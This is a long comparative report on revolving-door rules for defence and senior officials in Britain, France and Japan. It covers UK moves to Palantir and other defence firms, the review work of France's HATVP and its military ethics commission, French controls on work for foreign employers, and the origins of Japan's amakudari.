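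The Commission considered the reward risk low because Lincoln had made no decisions specific to Quantexa or its competitors. It also thought his information had lost much of its value in the six months since he left, partly because the government had published the defence strategies he had worked on. It was more worried about his contacts and, at the ministry's suggestion, added a ban on any engagement with government for Quantexa until 9 May 2027, on top of the standard lobbying ban. Quantexa confirmed that it understood the conditions. The ministry's letters on Stickland and Robinson record no such confirmation from their employers.

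An independent reviewer can be less strict than an official's former department. Lieutenant General Stuart Skeates applied to the Civil Service Commission because his last job was a civilian one, running the Home Office's illegal migration operations. He wanted to advise Singularity Defence, a Californian start-up developing air defence systems. The Home Office proposed that he avoid work connected with matters he had handled in office. In *Commission with Singularity Defence Corporation* (2026), the Commission rejected that limit as disproportionate. Skeates had left government 18 months earlier, had not worked in defence for over four years and had not dealt with the company. The Commission applied only the standard conditions, which had about six months left to run.

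That decision seems reasonable on the facts given, but the process behind it is harder to justify. Two lieutenant generals joined defence or technology companies at about the same time, and the one with the more recent military command did not get an independent review.

### Moves to AI and software companies

None of the 37 jobs was with a developer of frontier AI models such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The best-documented moves into AI are to companies that sell software to armed forces, above all Palantir. openDemocracy's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026) counted four hires from public defence in 2025:

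- Barnaby Kistruck, a policy director;
- Damian Parmenter, a director general;
- Laurence Lee, a former second permanent secretary, whose move Young and colleagues date to 2024;
- Leo Docherty, a former armed forces minister.

Young and colleagues found that Lee had helped write the ministry's 2022 AI strategy and met Palantir at least nine times between 2021 and 2023. He now advises Palantir's chief executive on "geostrategy".

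Kistruck's case shows what the Ministry of Defence permits below the top grades. He left on 31 August 2025 and became a senior counsellor at Palantir nine days later. The ministry told him not to use information about the Defence Industrial Strategy before its publication, and imposed its usual 12-month restrictions. He may deal with the ministry only through channels set out by its digital branch. ACOBA had been stricter with Docherty, barring him from any engagement with government on Palantir's behalf for two years after he left office. Kistruck was less senior but had worked on industrial strategy more recently. openDemocracy does not suggest Kistruck did anything wrong.

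In September 2025 the ministry announced a £1.5 billion "strategic partnership" with Palantir. *Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that Palantir also led a private review of how the ministry buys software, at about the time it won a £240 million contract without competition. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. These dealings would make former officials' knowledge of procurement plans unusually valuable to Palantir. They don't prove that the hires helped it win work, since a company whose software the ministry already uses has good reasons to recruit people who know it.

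Palantir denies having a revolving-door strategy. It told Young and colleagues that the 32 public-sector recruits they named were hired over about 15 years, that 14 no longer worked for or with it, and that six were veterans entitled to a second career. The journalists also found 37 current mid-ranking employees who came from the armed forces, the health service and government departments. Such people may have used the software every day and know what the customer wants next. The ministry's quarterly tables start at one-star rank and its civilian equivalent, so they omit moves by more junior staff.

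### The ministry's case and its critics

The ministry gives much the same reasons for approval in each letter on a three-star officer: the applicant had no official dealings with the company, does not expect to contact government in the new job, and will be under conditions that deal with the remaining risk. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* said the ministry carries out "comprehensive due diligence" on appointments that may cause concern and works to enforce its conditions. Eric Pickles, ACOBA's former chair and a harsh critic of the wider system, told Prospect that the ministry manages risk well compared with other departments.

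Pickles objects to the ministry's closeness to its contractors. He described a "cohort effect", in which officials look after colleagues who have just left because they expect the next group to do the same for them. If he is right, careful paperwork will not solve the problem, because the people assessing an application may want a similar job in a few years. An outside reviewer has less reason to be lenient, which is an argument for restoring independent advice on three- and four-star officers even if most decisions would stay the same.

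Elizabeth David-Barrett, who directs a corruption research centre at the University of Sussex, told Young and colleagues that regulators consider the risk too late. Doverty had made a similar complaint. The ministry does ask about past dealings, but in the published letters it rates the reward risk as low partly on the basis of the applicant's own account.

Chris Cole, of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, wants lobbying bans of at least five years because the run-up to a defence contract can take that long or longer. His argument is strongest for the one- and two-star grades, whose bans last only 12 months. One former ministry special adviser left in August 2023, joined the German defence company Helsing in November, and returned to the ministry with his new employer in February 2024 for a "routine industry engagement" meeting. Prospect found no evidence that he had broken any rule.

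Longer bans would still depend on someone noticing a breach. The ministry recorded no breaches in the three years that Prospect examined, but the National Audit Office's 2017 findings give little reason to rely on such a record. In 2025 a possible breach came to light when The Times reported that Brigadier Philip Kimber had joined meetings at Elbit Systems UK within weeks of leaving the Army, to help with a £2 billion bid he had once overseen. According to Democracy for Sale's *Palantir among arms giants snapping up ex-Tory defence ministers*, he sat off camera at one meeting and admitted that he "should not be there". The ministry opened an investigation. In October 2026 Susan Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption called for the National Audit Office to examine whether the ministry follows conflict-of-interest rules.

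## How does France decide whether an official may take a private job?

France reviews each official's move to a private company individually rather than imposing a general waiting period. The reviewer compares the proposed job with what the applicant did in office, and can refuse it. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, known by its French initials HATVP, reviews moves by ministers and the most senior officials. Most other officials need permission from the public body that employs them.

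### An authority outside the ministries

The High Authority has a president and twelve other members. Three courts elect two members each: the Council of State, the highest administrative court; the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases; and the Court of Accounts (Cour des comptes), which audits public spending. The government chooses two, and the president of each house of parliament chooses two. Members serve a single six-year term, and nobody can dismiss them. HATVP's *Rapport d’activité 2025* gives a budget of €12.7 million and a staff of 79, who also check politicians' declarations of assets and run a register of lobbyists.

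Parliament created the High Authority in 2013 and gave it the cases of former ministers and the heads of the largest local authorities. A separate commission had dealt with civil servants since 1991. From 2007, civil servants had to consult it before any move to the private sector, and it eventually got more requests than it could handle. In 2019 it received 9,080 requests and gave 4,840 opinions. A law passed that August, which took effect in February 2020, abolished the commission and moved cases involving the most sensitive posts to the High Authority and the rest to employers.

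Jean Maïa, the High Authority's president, writes in *La HATVP, douze ans au service de l'intégrité publique* (2026) that Parliament made the transfer so that the opinions would carry the weight of an independent body, and so that one body would follow an official's interests from appointment to departure. Doverty's complaint that Britain looks at the risks too late therefore applies less to France, at least for the top posts.

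### From request to ruling

A French customs officer who had run units in several offices wanted to become "customs director" of a private company. His request reached the High Authority by the longer of the two routes.

About 15,000 people hold posts for which the High Authority must rule on any move to the private sector. They include ministers, their political advisers, the French president's staff, members of independent regulators, heads of ministry directorates, chief executives of larger local authorities and hospital directors. Ministers apply to the High Authority themselves, while an official's employer sends in the file. Members of the armed forces have their own ethics commission.

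All other officials ask their employer, who decides. An employer with serious doubts consults an ethics officer, an adviser whom each public body is supposed to appoint. It refers the request to the High Authority only if the doubts remain. In the customs case, the minister referred the request there after hearing from the ethics officer.

The duty to ask lasts for three years after a person leaves office. For officials it covers self-employment and paid work for any private company or private-law body. For former ministers it covers only self-employment and paid work for businesses, including public bodies that operate commercially. The High Authority looks at how an organisation earns its money in practice. It declined to rule on a former minister's plan to join the charitable foundation of the energy company Engie, because the foundation sells nothing and does not depend on income from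 competitive business. That reading follows the law, but it leaves former ministers free to join a large company's foundation without review.

The High Authority has two months to answer, weekends included, and its silence counts as unconditional approval. According to Maïa, it has never missed the deadline. Its decisions on moves to private work took 46.8 days on average in 2025, up from 42.1 the year before. The rule protects applicants from delay but puts the public at risk if the High Authority lacks the staff to keep up, because moves would then be approved without a decision.

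There are three possible outcomes:

- **Approval:** the applicant may take the job as described.
- **Conditional approval:** the conditions last for up to three years and typically bar contact with the old department.
- **Refusal:** the High Authority sees a risk that no condition could prevent.

The new employer receives a copy of any refusal or conditions. The official's ministry may be stricter than the High Authority but not more lenient. If someone takes a job without asking, the High Authority can open the case itself within three months of finding out.

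An applicant can ask the High Authority to reconsider, though it rejected both requests it decided in 2025. The applicant can also appeal to the Council of State, whose ruling is final. Although the Council elects two of the High Authority's members, it annulled two of the seven opinions it ruled on in 2025.

### The criminal test

The High Authority first asks whether the new job might be a crime. Under article 432-13 of the penal code, a former official commits the offence of unlawful taking of interests by working for, advising or investing in a private company within three years of having done any of the following in office:

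- supervised or inspected the company;
- signed contracts with it, or given an opinion on them;
- proposed decisions about its operations to the responsible authority, or given an opinion on such decisions.

A prosecutor does not have to show that the official did the company a favour, which avoids the main difficulty with using bribery law. Even so, prosecutions were rare. In 2011 an official commission found it paradoxical that France relied mainly on criminal law to deal with conflicts of interest when prosecutors seldom used it. Checking jobs in advance was meant to fix this.

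Parliament created the offence in 1919 with a five-year period, cut the period to three years in 2007, and extended the offence to ministers in 2013. The three years run from the official's last relevant act, not from the day they leave government. An official who stopped dealing with a company two years before resigning would have one year left.

The High Authority decides only whether a move creates a risk of a crime, not whether a crime would take place. Even a small role in an inspection can be enough, as a case from the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, shows. An inspector there wanted to join a company in the sector she regulated. She had helped to inspect another company that owned more than 30% of it, and article 432-13 also covers businesses linked in this way. She had taken part only in the last days of the inspection and had no decisive influence on its findings. The High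 Authority refused the move, and in June 2025 the Council of State agreed that it would expose her to prosecution.

The French test relies on records, such as who signed the inspection report. The result looks harsh here, since she had done little to help either company, but a test based on influence would require someone to estimate how much each member of an inspection team had influenced the outcome, largely from the account of the person who wants the job.

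Critics say that the High Authority blocks jobs over largely theoretical risks and should let people decide whether to take them. Maïa answers that the rules also protect the state's reputation, and cites an opinion that the jurist Denis Piveteau gave to the Council of State in 1996. Piveteau argued that a person who commits this offence is not guilty of corruption but of "having exposed himself to malicious gossip".

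The Council of State has set limits to this caution. An adviser to the education minister wanted to join a television company after giving an opinion on its partnership agreement with the ministry. The High Authority refused, because article 432-13 covers opinions on "contracts of any kind". The Council of State annulled the refusal because the agreement stated general intentions and contained no precise commitments, payments or legal benefits, so it was not a contract under the law.

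For ministers, the criminal test can cover many companies, because ministers take decisions about whole industries. In 2023 the Council of State upheld a finding of criminal risk against a former junior minister for digital affairs who wanted to join the board of a leading technology company. The company's group had received state subsidies under several support plans for the sector.

### The ethical test

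If a job passes the criminal test, the High Authority considers whether it could compromise, or appear to compromise, the normal working, independence or neutrality of the administration. It checks whether the official used their public post to prepare the move, for instance by treating the company favourably, and whether the new job will involve approaching former colleagues or subordinates who may find it hard to say no.

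The customs officer failed this test. The Council of State held that his contacts justified a refusal, although his detailed knowledge of how customs chooses its targets was not enough to do so. Regional customs offices work closely together and their staff often move between them, so in the new job he would regularly have dealt with former colleagues wherever he went. The court concluded that no condition could prevent this.

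The High Authority did allow the former deputy head of the industry and energy minister's private office to become vice-president for institutional affairs at a satellite maker, on condition that he did not approach the minister, his former colleagues in the private office or the Directorate General for Enterprises, a government department for business policy. He appealed, arguing that a ban covering the entire directorate was excessive. The Council of State disagreed, because he had been in a position to know about all of the minister's business and would be dealing with people he had held authority over.

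The satellite maker's recruit could do much of his job while avoiding a short list of offices, but the customs officer could hardly do his without meeting old colleagues. An official with contacts across a whole service is therefore harder to clear for a private job than one with contacts in a few known offices, even if the second official was far more senior.

The High Authority can still impose broad conditions or refuse a move. In 2025 it allowed the head of a regional health agency to join a private non-profit hospital group, but barred contact with several ministries and their ministers' offices for three years. It refused to let a ministerial adviser on small businesses join the dominant trade body for home services, because the body's ties with the ministers and their advisers were too close.

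The ethical test also allows the High Authority to use its judgement in an applicant's favour. It saw no risk in a move to Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity company, because the company's interests largely coincided with the state's. The state had helped to launch the company, and public bodies held 39% of its capital. The High Authority cannot consider such shared interests in the criminal test, because the courts have not recognised them as a defence.

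### What the 2025 figures count

The High Authority gave 641 opinions in 2025. They cover people entering government as well as people leaving it, because ministers' advisers and some senior officials who have recently worked in business also need clearance before they start.

| Kind of case | Opinions | Approved with conditions | Approved without conditions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving for private work | 391 (369 on the merits) | 78.6% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
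| Entering government from the private sector | 238 | 73.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Serving officials starting or taking over a company part-time | 12 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | 641 (611 on the merits) | 76.7% | 20.3% | 3.0% |

The percentages leave out cases that the High Authority set aside without examining them, usually because they were outside its remit.

HATVP's *Chiffres clefs 2025*, a one-page summary of the year, gives the refusal rate as 3%. That figure is correct, but it understates how often departing officials were refused, because it includes well over 200 people who were taking up public posts. All of the roughly 18 refusals concerned departures, so the rate for departing officials was 4.9%. For former ministers it was 10%, or three cases out of 30.

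These figures are more informative than the British ones because they include refusals, but they still leave out officials whom the system deters without refusing them. The Cour des comptes' *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025) points out that some officials give up their plans after talking to their employer or ethics officer, and that those in inspection jobs already know a move to the private sector will be difficult. Others may turn down a job after seeing the conditions placed on the move.

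The refusal rate also depends on which cases employers refer. In 2024 only 26 opinions, or 4.4% of the total, concerned officials whose employers could choose whether to refer them, but these accounted for 44% of the refusals for departures. The refusal rate for the senior officials who must go to the High Authority was therefore lower than the overall rate for departures. Maïa found that some employers had already identified a clear conflict and wanted the refusal to come from someone else.

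### Weak checks after approval

The High Authority attaches conditions to almost four in five of the departures it rules on, so the effect of its rulings depends largely on whether former officials comply. It can ask them for explanations and documents, but it has no legal right to ask their new employer or their old ministry. It therefore has to rely on the people with the most reason to hide a breach. In 2025 it set up a small unit to search public sources, which might notice an undeclared job but is unlikely to learn of a private phone call.

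Publishing opinions helps a little, because journalists and competitors can then look out for breaches. The High Authority released nearly 200 opinions in 2025 and always publishes those on former ministers, ministers' advisers and the president's staff. It seldom publishes refusals in full.

The Cour des comptes judged the monitoring of conditions haphazard and found penalties very rare. The rules allow heavier penalties than in Britain. A retired official can lose up to 20% of their pension for three years, and a contract employee can lose their public job without notice or compensation. But the High Authority has to leave it to the employer to impose these penalties. When a former minister breaks the rules, the High Authority publishes a special report and sends the file to a prosecutor.

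On 24 January 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down one of the strongest penalties. For three years, public bodies could not hire on contract anyone who had ignored the High Authority's opinion or taken a private job without asking. The ban mattered because many former officials want to return to public work. One former ministerial adviser, who had taken private work without permission, faced the ban when he tried to join another minister's office. The Council struck it down because it was a punishment that applied automatically, so nobody could consider the circumstances of the individual case.

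The ruling left parliament free to write a new ban that allows for such judgement, and gave it until 31 January 2026 to do so. Parliament had not acted when Maïa published his review in May. The gap affects contract staff, whose number in the French public service rose by more than 300,000 between 2015 and 2023.

Employers' checks vary even more. The Cour des comptes found them fairly effective in central government, still being introduced in local government and absent from the great majority of hospitals. Only five of the High Authority's opinions in 2025 concerned hospital staff. Nobody knows how many moves go unreviewed, because the only estimate of all moves, around 10,000 people, dates from 2019.

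Ethics officers do not always have the independence their role requires. Élise Untermaier-Kerléo, a law lecturer who chairs an association of local government ethics officers, has pointed out that a public body can appoint its own head of human resources as ethics officer. She also found that employers often avoid a formal review by telling employees to consult the ethics officer themselves and pass on the answer, which lets employees choose which facts to mention.

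According to Maïa, the OECD's 2026 assessment found that France met 100% of the criteria for the quality of its conflict-of-interest rules and 78% of those for putting them into practice, compared with averages of 80% and 45% for member countries. The auditors also found that France falls short in putting its rules into practice.

### The five-year check on foreign influence

A July 2024 law added a check on whether a former office-holder's new job might serve a foreign power. The check applies for five years after the person leaves office, two years longer than the criminal and ethical tests. It covers former ministers, members of independent regulators and heads of the largest local authorities, who must submit every private job for review during that time.

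The High Authority considers whether the new employer is a foreign principal, such as a foreign state, or is likely to act for one. It then asks whether the applicant would probably try to influence French public decisions in the job. A former minister could therefore work for a foreign company if the role involved no such influence.

The High Authority examined 30 jobs on this basis in 2025 and refused none, though it urged some applicants to be careful. Thirty cases are too few to show how strict it will be. The law has two evident gaps. It doesn't cover civil servants, though the High Authority suggests that the check could be useful for some of them, such as ambassadors. Parliament also forgot to state that the High Authority may attach conditions on grounds of foreign influence. If it may not, it would have to either refuse a job or approve it with no safeguards.

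### What the High Authority's president wants to change

Maïa's review is partly an institution's assessment of itself, but it draws on evidence from more than forty people and organisations, including business groups and Transparency International France. He would keep the basic structure. His most important proposal on job moves is a right to demand information from officials' former departments and new employers, backed by fines that grow until they answer. This would deal with the main weakness in monitoring. He does not ask for the power to fine people who break the conditions on their moves, and would apply the High Authority's other new fines only to people who fail to file required declarations.

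He also wants parliament to replace the penalty that the Constitutional Council struck down, and to state explicitly that the High Authority can set conditions on foreign-influence grounds. Under his proposals, ethics officers would get firmer guarantees of independence, a national directory, and the High Authority's opinions on cases from their own administration. The law does not currently require anyone to tell them the outcome.

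Maïa also suggests that parliament could narrow the criminal offence by exempting some public bodies. Article 432-13 treats a publicly owned body as a private company if it competes in a market under private-law rules. In 2025 this was an obstacle for a director at the Caisse des dépôts, a state-owned financial group, who wanted to move to one of the group's subsidiaries. She had represented the Caisse when it bought services from that subsidiary. Maïa's reasons are that it is hard to predict which public bodies the rule covers and that a move within the public sector carries less risk of private gain. He would keep the rule for companies owned by local authorities, where he considers the conflicts of interest real.

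The other change would replace the 30% ownership rule that caught the data-protection inspector. Maïa calls the threshold arbitrary and would instead test whether the new job is a way around the ban on joining the original company. That would be fairer to someone in the inspector's position, who might be able to show that the two businesses are separate in practice. But the test would be harder to apply, because it calls for judgement, whereas anyone can look up a shareholding. It could therefore work against Maïa's stated aim of making the rules more predictable.

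In the longer term he would hand more cases to employers and keep only the most exposed posts for the High Authority. He advises against doing this yet, because too many employers still do not carry out the checks they are already responsible for.

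## Who checks French generals, arms engineers and intelligence officers?

The military ethics commission (*commission de déontologie des militaires*) reviews members of the French armed forces, such as a general who wants to join an arms company, instead of the High Authority. The commission only gives advice, and the defence minister makes the decision, or the interior minister for the gendarmerie, a police force with military status.

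### The commission and the minister

The minister has two months to tell applicants whether the job is compatible with their past duties, and must consult the commission first. When the applicant comes from the army, navy or air force, nine people sit on it, according to a 2015 ministry reply to an MP in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 83516*:

- a member of the Council of State, who chairs it;
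- a senior member of the Cour des comptes;
- one person chosen for their expertise;
- four generals or admirals;
- a member of the ministry's own inspectorate;
- the ministry's director of human resources.

Six of the commission's nine members come from the armed forces or the ministry, and the ministry also supplies the staff. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction N°1/ARM/RMDA-RG CDM relative à l'organisation du Pôle déontologie* (2024), the unit that runs the commission reports directly to the minister, who appoints the unit's head. The head directs the investigation of each file and has the commission's opinions drafted. At the High Authority, by contrast, courts and parliament choose most members, and a minister cannot overrule a refusal.

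The commission's task is also narrower. The instruction describes its job as preventing the crime of unlawful taking of interests, which carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000 or more. It does not mention the High Authority's second test, which asks whether a job would compromise the administration's independence or neutrality. A general who never dealt with a company while in office could pass the criminal test even if his new job there would involve regular contact with people he used to command.

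Even so, French generals face more outside scrutiny than British ones. The British Ministry of Defence now appears to decide by itself on the cases of its three- and four-star officers, while the French minister at least hears from a commission chaired by a judge.

A 2016 ministry reply, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 11143*, lists which members of the French forces must declare private paid work after they leave. Generals, admirals, military arms engineers, supply officers and some technical and administrative officers must do so for three years, as must anyone in the forces who was responsible for contracts. Other officers must apply if they take certain kinds of leave, including career-change leave. On that list, an infantry colonel who retired outright and had never been responsible for a contract did not have to apply, even if he had advised on which vehicles to buy.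 The criminal offence would still have applied to him.

### What the commission decided

The most detailed figures are from 2014, when the commission met 13 times, examined 326 files and interviewed 16 applicants, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 81831*. Generals and admirals accounted for 61 of the files.

| Opinion in 2014 | Generals and admirals | All other ranks |
|---|---|---|
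| Cleared | 32 | 217 |
| Cleared with conditions | 14 | 1 |
| Refused | 3 | 1 |
| No ruling on compatibility | 12 | 46 |
| Total | 61 | 265 |

The commission ruled on compatibility in 49 of the generals' files and refused three, about 6%. One refusal applied only to the proposal "as it stood", which presumably left room for a revised one. The year before, it had refused one general out of 52, or 2%, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 37850*. With numbers this small, two or three difficult cases can triple the rate.

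The gap between ranks is more striking. Outside the generals' group, the commission cleared 217 of 219 people without conditions. Most of them probably had little influence that a company would pay for. But the 219 include majors and colonels, some of whom manage equipment programmes day to day. The commission decided the cases of 76 officers at that level, imposing conditions on one and turning down another.

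The conditions may also have been mild. The ministry said the commission adds them to draw a person's attention to the criminal risk, which sounds more like a warning than like the High Authority's three-year bans on contact. The figures count the commission's opinions, so they do not show how often the minister did not follow them.

The latest published total appears to be 310 files in 2015, with no breakdown by result. The head of the unit that runs the commission has to write an annual activity report, but the ministry does not seem to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the commission has become stricter since, or whether generals are still the only group it often restricts.

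The ministry put the annual cost of the checks at about €35,000, excluding the secretariat. The people who studied the files received €381.12 for every five, or about €76 per file. That may be enough to check a sergeant joining a haulage firm, but it does not pay for much investigation of an admiral's dealings with a shipbuilder.

In 2013 François Cornut-Gentille, an MP who asked for several of these figures, also told the minister that the spouses of several generals worked, or had worked, in the defence industry. The ministry replied that it was in no way the commission's role to judge what spouses did for a living. The Druyun case in the United States, in which Boeing employed the official's daughter, shows why a relative's job can matter.

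### A ministry that finds jobs and judges them

In January 2026, two officers who manage generals' careers testified before the defence committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 28*, 2026). One of them, Rear Admiral Pierre Saucède, runs a service set up in 2005 to help generals and admirals move into civilian life. It takes in about 100 of them each year, and 70 to 75% find new work.

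The service has six staff and a budget of just over €1 million. It pays for coaching and training, organises events and takes generals to meet executives of partner companies. It first writes to officers about 18 months before they reach the age limit, which is 59 for most of the armed forces and 66 for arms engineers. About half tell Saucède that they want or need to work full time, mostly to pay for their children's studies.

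Of the 76 who found work in 2025, 20 went into auditing and consultancy and 18 into the arms industry, at companies ranging from Dassault and Thales to small suppliers. About ten stayed with the state on contract, and nine went into teaching and training. Saucède also told the committee that 18 generals "serve" in the arms industry, but these are the same 18 he listed as finding work that year, so the total number of generals working in the industry is probably much higher. Some of the consultants may also have arms makers as clients.

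The minister therefore oversees a service that succeeds when a company hires a general, and also decides whether the general may accept the job. Saucède described part of his job as "selling" the general-officer brand to employers. A refusal deprives his service of a placement and may irritate a company that it hopes will hire someone else next year. Even without acting improperly, officials who have spent a year and a half helping a colleague find work may be inclined to see the job as harmless.

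The ministry also has an interest in where generals go to work. One MP asked whether the service used them to spread French influence. Saucède said that it contributed, directly or indirectly, to the armed forces' influence strategy. As a success, he cited a new post of defence adviser to the head of SNCF, the national railway, which would help to move troops towards NATO's borders. That is a sensible use of a general, but the ministry is a poor judge of whether an officer should take a job when it may want him there.

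The ministry has three answers. First, Saucède told MPs that his service was not a placement agency, because it could not put generals into posts and their own wishes came first. Second, he pointed to two checks, the commission and a newer control on work for foreign employers. General Hervé Pierre, who heads the office that manages generals' careers, added that some files were debated at length. Third, when an MP asked in 2016 whether the commission could be abolished, the ministry called it an essential human resources tool that gave soldiers legal protection and so helped them change careers successfully.

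This last argument is right about prosecutions, since no officer gains from a job that ends in court. It is weaker for a legal job that gives one company unusual access to the ministry. The general, the employer and the career-change service would all benefit from approval, while rival bidders and taxpayers have no seat on the commission.

The service may still prevent some harm, because an officer who can count on help finding work has less reason to please a contractor while in uniform. Saucède said officers serve better if they know they will have support when they leave. Nobody has measured the effect. Britain's system offers no such reassurance, and Saucède said he knew of no equivalent service there or in the United States.

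French generals also remain under military discipline after they retire. They must declare every new activity to Pierre's office, and the minister can recall them to duty until they are 67, whatever job they hold. In 2025 two generals were struck off. Pierre mentioned this when asked about retired generals who comment on television, so military discipline seems to restrain what they say in public more than what they do for employers.

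Some people work for a company while serving part-time in the military reserve. The *Rapport annuel du Référent ministériel déontologue et alerte* for 2020, by the ministry's ethics officer, Tenneroni, describes a charter meant to keep the two roles apart. The charter addresses the risk that reservists look for sales, influence the choice of suppliers or pick up privileged information while in uniform. Every reservist had to sign it by the end of 2020.

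At the hearing, Aurélien Saintoul, a left-wing MP, raised the idea of placing the commission under the High Authority or abolishing it, which he attributed to Didier Migaud, a former president of the High Authority. Pierre had no personal view on the High Authority's role but insisted that some form of ethics check must remain. A transfer would separate the two aims while leaving the career-change service intact. But the High Authority would need more staff, with clearance to read secret files, and its decisions are already taking longer.

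### Civilians and the police officer who wanted to join a football club

Civilian defence officials follow the same rules as other French officials, so the High Authority decides cases involving the most senior posts and managers decide most others. The defence minister and the minister's political advisers also go to the High Authority, as ministers and advisers in other ministries do.

The route therefore depends more on a person's legal status than on what they know. At the arms procurement agency, the ministry's largest buyer, a military engineer applies to the minister through the commission, while a civilian working on the same contract asks a manager. The agency has written a guide for military staff who leave. Tenneroni found that in 2020, the first year of the new system, ethics officers were regularly consulted on cases going to the military commission, but rarely or never on civilians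 leaving for private companies. Practice may have changed since then. If it hasn't, managers are deciding most civilian moves without the specialist advice that the law provides for.

Checks on intelligence officers are split in the same way. A police officer in the Nantes regional intelligence service wanted to become head of safety and security at the football club FC Nantes from June 2023. His prefect, the senior state official responsible, refused permission after consulting the police ethics officer. A judge in Rennes suspended that decision and ordered a new review. The prefect then sent the case to the High Authority, which refused the move in July 2023.

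The officer's job had included assessing the risk of hooliganism before the club's matches and suggesting security measures around the ground. His suggestions could be used in agreements under which the club repaid the state for some policing costs. The High Authority saw a substantial risk that he would commit the offence of unlawful taking of interests. The Council of State upheld the refusal in June 2025 (Conseil d'État, *5ème et 6ème chambres réunies*, 2025). It rejected his argument that the High Authority was in effect banning officials from working for any company they had met through their duties, because the High Authority had examined the tasks he actually performed.

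The connection between his work and the club's money was weak. He did not negotiate the agreements, and according to the ruling, his proposals were only "likely to be used" in preparing them. A club would also benefit in obvious practical ways from hiring someone who knew its violent supporters. But he had advised the state on matters that could affect how much the club paid, and whether he had favoured it is irrelevant under French law.

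Under the ministry's 2016 list, a gendarme of similar rank doing the same work would have had to declare the new job only if he had been responsible for contracts. An outside authority and then a court examined a junior police officer's move to a football club, and their reasons are public, while the reasons for clearing a general's move to a missile maker normally stay inside the ministry.

### Ten years of checks on work for foreign employers

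The newer control Saucède referred to is article 42 of the military programming law of 1 August 2023. It addresses a different danger, that a foreign state will hire a French specialist for their knowledge. The Ministère des Armées' *Publication du décret de mise en œuvre de l’article 42* (2023) says the aim is to keep strategic know-how from foreign powers. The control took effect on 1 January 2024.

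The Ministère de la défense's *Circulaire relative au contrôle préalable de l’exercice d’activités* (2024) explains how it works. A soldier or civilian official must declare a planned job if three conditions are met:

- **The old post:** it is on a list of sensitive posts in fields such as nuclear deterrence, anti-submarine warfare, cyber defence, intelligence and special forces.
- **The new employer or client:** it is a foreign state or local authority, or a company based abroad or under foreign control.
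- **The work:** it concerns defence or security, so a job with a foreign bank or hospital does not count.

The duty lasts for ten years after the person leaves the sensitive post, compared with three years for the ordinary conflict-of-interest check. It also covers people who held such posts as far back as January 2014, and the ministry had to trace those who had already left. The list of posts is secret. Staff learn that their post is on it when they take up the post, or ideally while they are being considered for it. Doverty wanted British officials to hear about the rules this early. The French staff also receive a reminder when they leave.

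Applicants must declare the job at least two months before it starts. On the form, they state when the employer first made contact, name the intermediaries, list where they have travelled in the past five years and disclose what career details they have already given the employer. The minister's office then consults the intelligence services. The office can take an extra month for complex cases. If it does not object in time, the applicant may take the job.

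The minister can block a job only after finding that it risks revealing know-how needed for military operations and that the disclosure would harm the nation's fundamental interests. The applicant has at least 15 days to prepare a defence. Anyone who ignores a refusal, or fails to declare a job, faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The employment contract is void, and the ministry can withdraw decorations and cut the person's pension by up to half for as long as the work continues, to a maximum of ten years. These penalties are far heavier than those for breaching the High Authority's conditions.

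Article 42 has a large exemption for people joining a company that holds a French licence to make or trade in weapons. They do not have to declare the job, so an anti-submarine specialist could join a licensed French manufacturer and work on its exports without this check. The exemption presumably covers most of the 18 generals who went into the arms industry, in which case only the commission, of Saucède's two checks, would apply to them.

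Saucède gave the Assemblée nationale one example, a senior maritime affairs officer who was working for a foreign state on maritime security. The ministry looked into it and found no problem. Saucède gave no figures for declarations or refusals, but said that very few generals worked abroad.

Parliament has since extended the idea to scientists. Article 33 of the *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) covers people with critical knowledge who work at restricted research sites, including people in private companies. Employers must list these staff, and the responsible minister decides who is covered and has each of them notified. For five years after leaving, those covered must declare any paid work for a foreign employer in a protected scientific field. The minister may object only if there is a serious risk that their knowledge will be diverted to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.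 Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers are exempt.

The Council of State (Conseil d'État) had reviewed the bill in its *Avis sur un projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026). It accepted that the control could restrict people's freedom to work and do business, but found it proportionate, partly because it was limited to five years and to a narrow category of knowledge.

The same law requires current intelligence officers, and former ones for ten years after they leave, to show the minister any book or other work about the services before publishing it. The minister can demand changes and, if the author refuses, block publication. The rule does not cover an officer who joins a French security company and describes the services' methods to colleagues in a meeting, because nothing is published. Only the ordinary secrecy laws and the checks on the job itself would apply.

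## What is amakudari, and did Japan's reforms end it?

Britain and France check whether a particular official should take a particular job. Japan's reforms instead targeted *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), in which ministries found jobs for their retiring officials as a routine part of managing staff. Parliament banned the practice in 2007 by revising the National Public Service Act, and the ban took effect in 2008. Ministries no longer place their retirees openly, but the education ministry kept placing its own covertly for years, and the career system that made the practice so useful has changed only slowly.

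### Why ministries found jobs for their staff

An average ministry hired only about 20 people a year for its elite "career" track, according to the Nippon.com article *Ending “Amakudari” Descent from Heaven at Last?* (2017). These recruits had passed the hardest civil service exam and could expect to reach management. Jones explains in *The Influence of Amakudari on the Japanese Legal System* (2015) that a ministry promoted everyone in the same year's intake at the same pace until the senior posts began to run out. They then competed for fewer and fewer places, up to the single post of vice-minister, the ministry's top official. Members of an intake were expected, by an unspoken rule, to treat each other as equals, so it was awkward for one to give another orders.

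Kato (2017) writes in *Getting to the Root of Amakudari* that career officials customarily retired by their late fifties, around the time that one of their intake became vice-minister. The ministry could hardly dismiss the rest of the intake, since public servants had strong job protection until the retirement age. It was easier to offer them jobs elsewhere with similar benefits, which the personnel division looked for. Officials had little choice but to rely on the division, because most Japanese companies kept their employees for life and seldom hired people in mid-career, and ministries trained generalists, whose skills were hard to sell at 55.

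Lower-ranking "non-career" officials usually stayed until the retirement age, which had long been 60 for most of them, and then needed income for perhaps 20 more years. Ministries acquired many of their attached agencies partly to give these retirees jobs.

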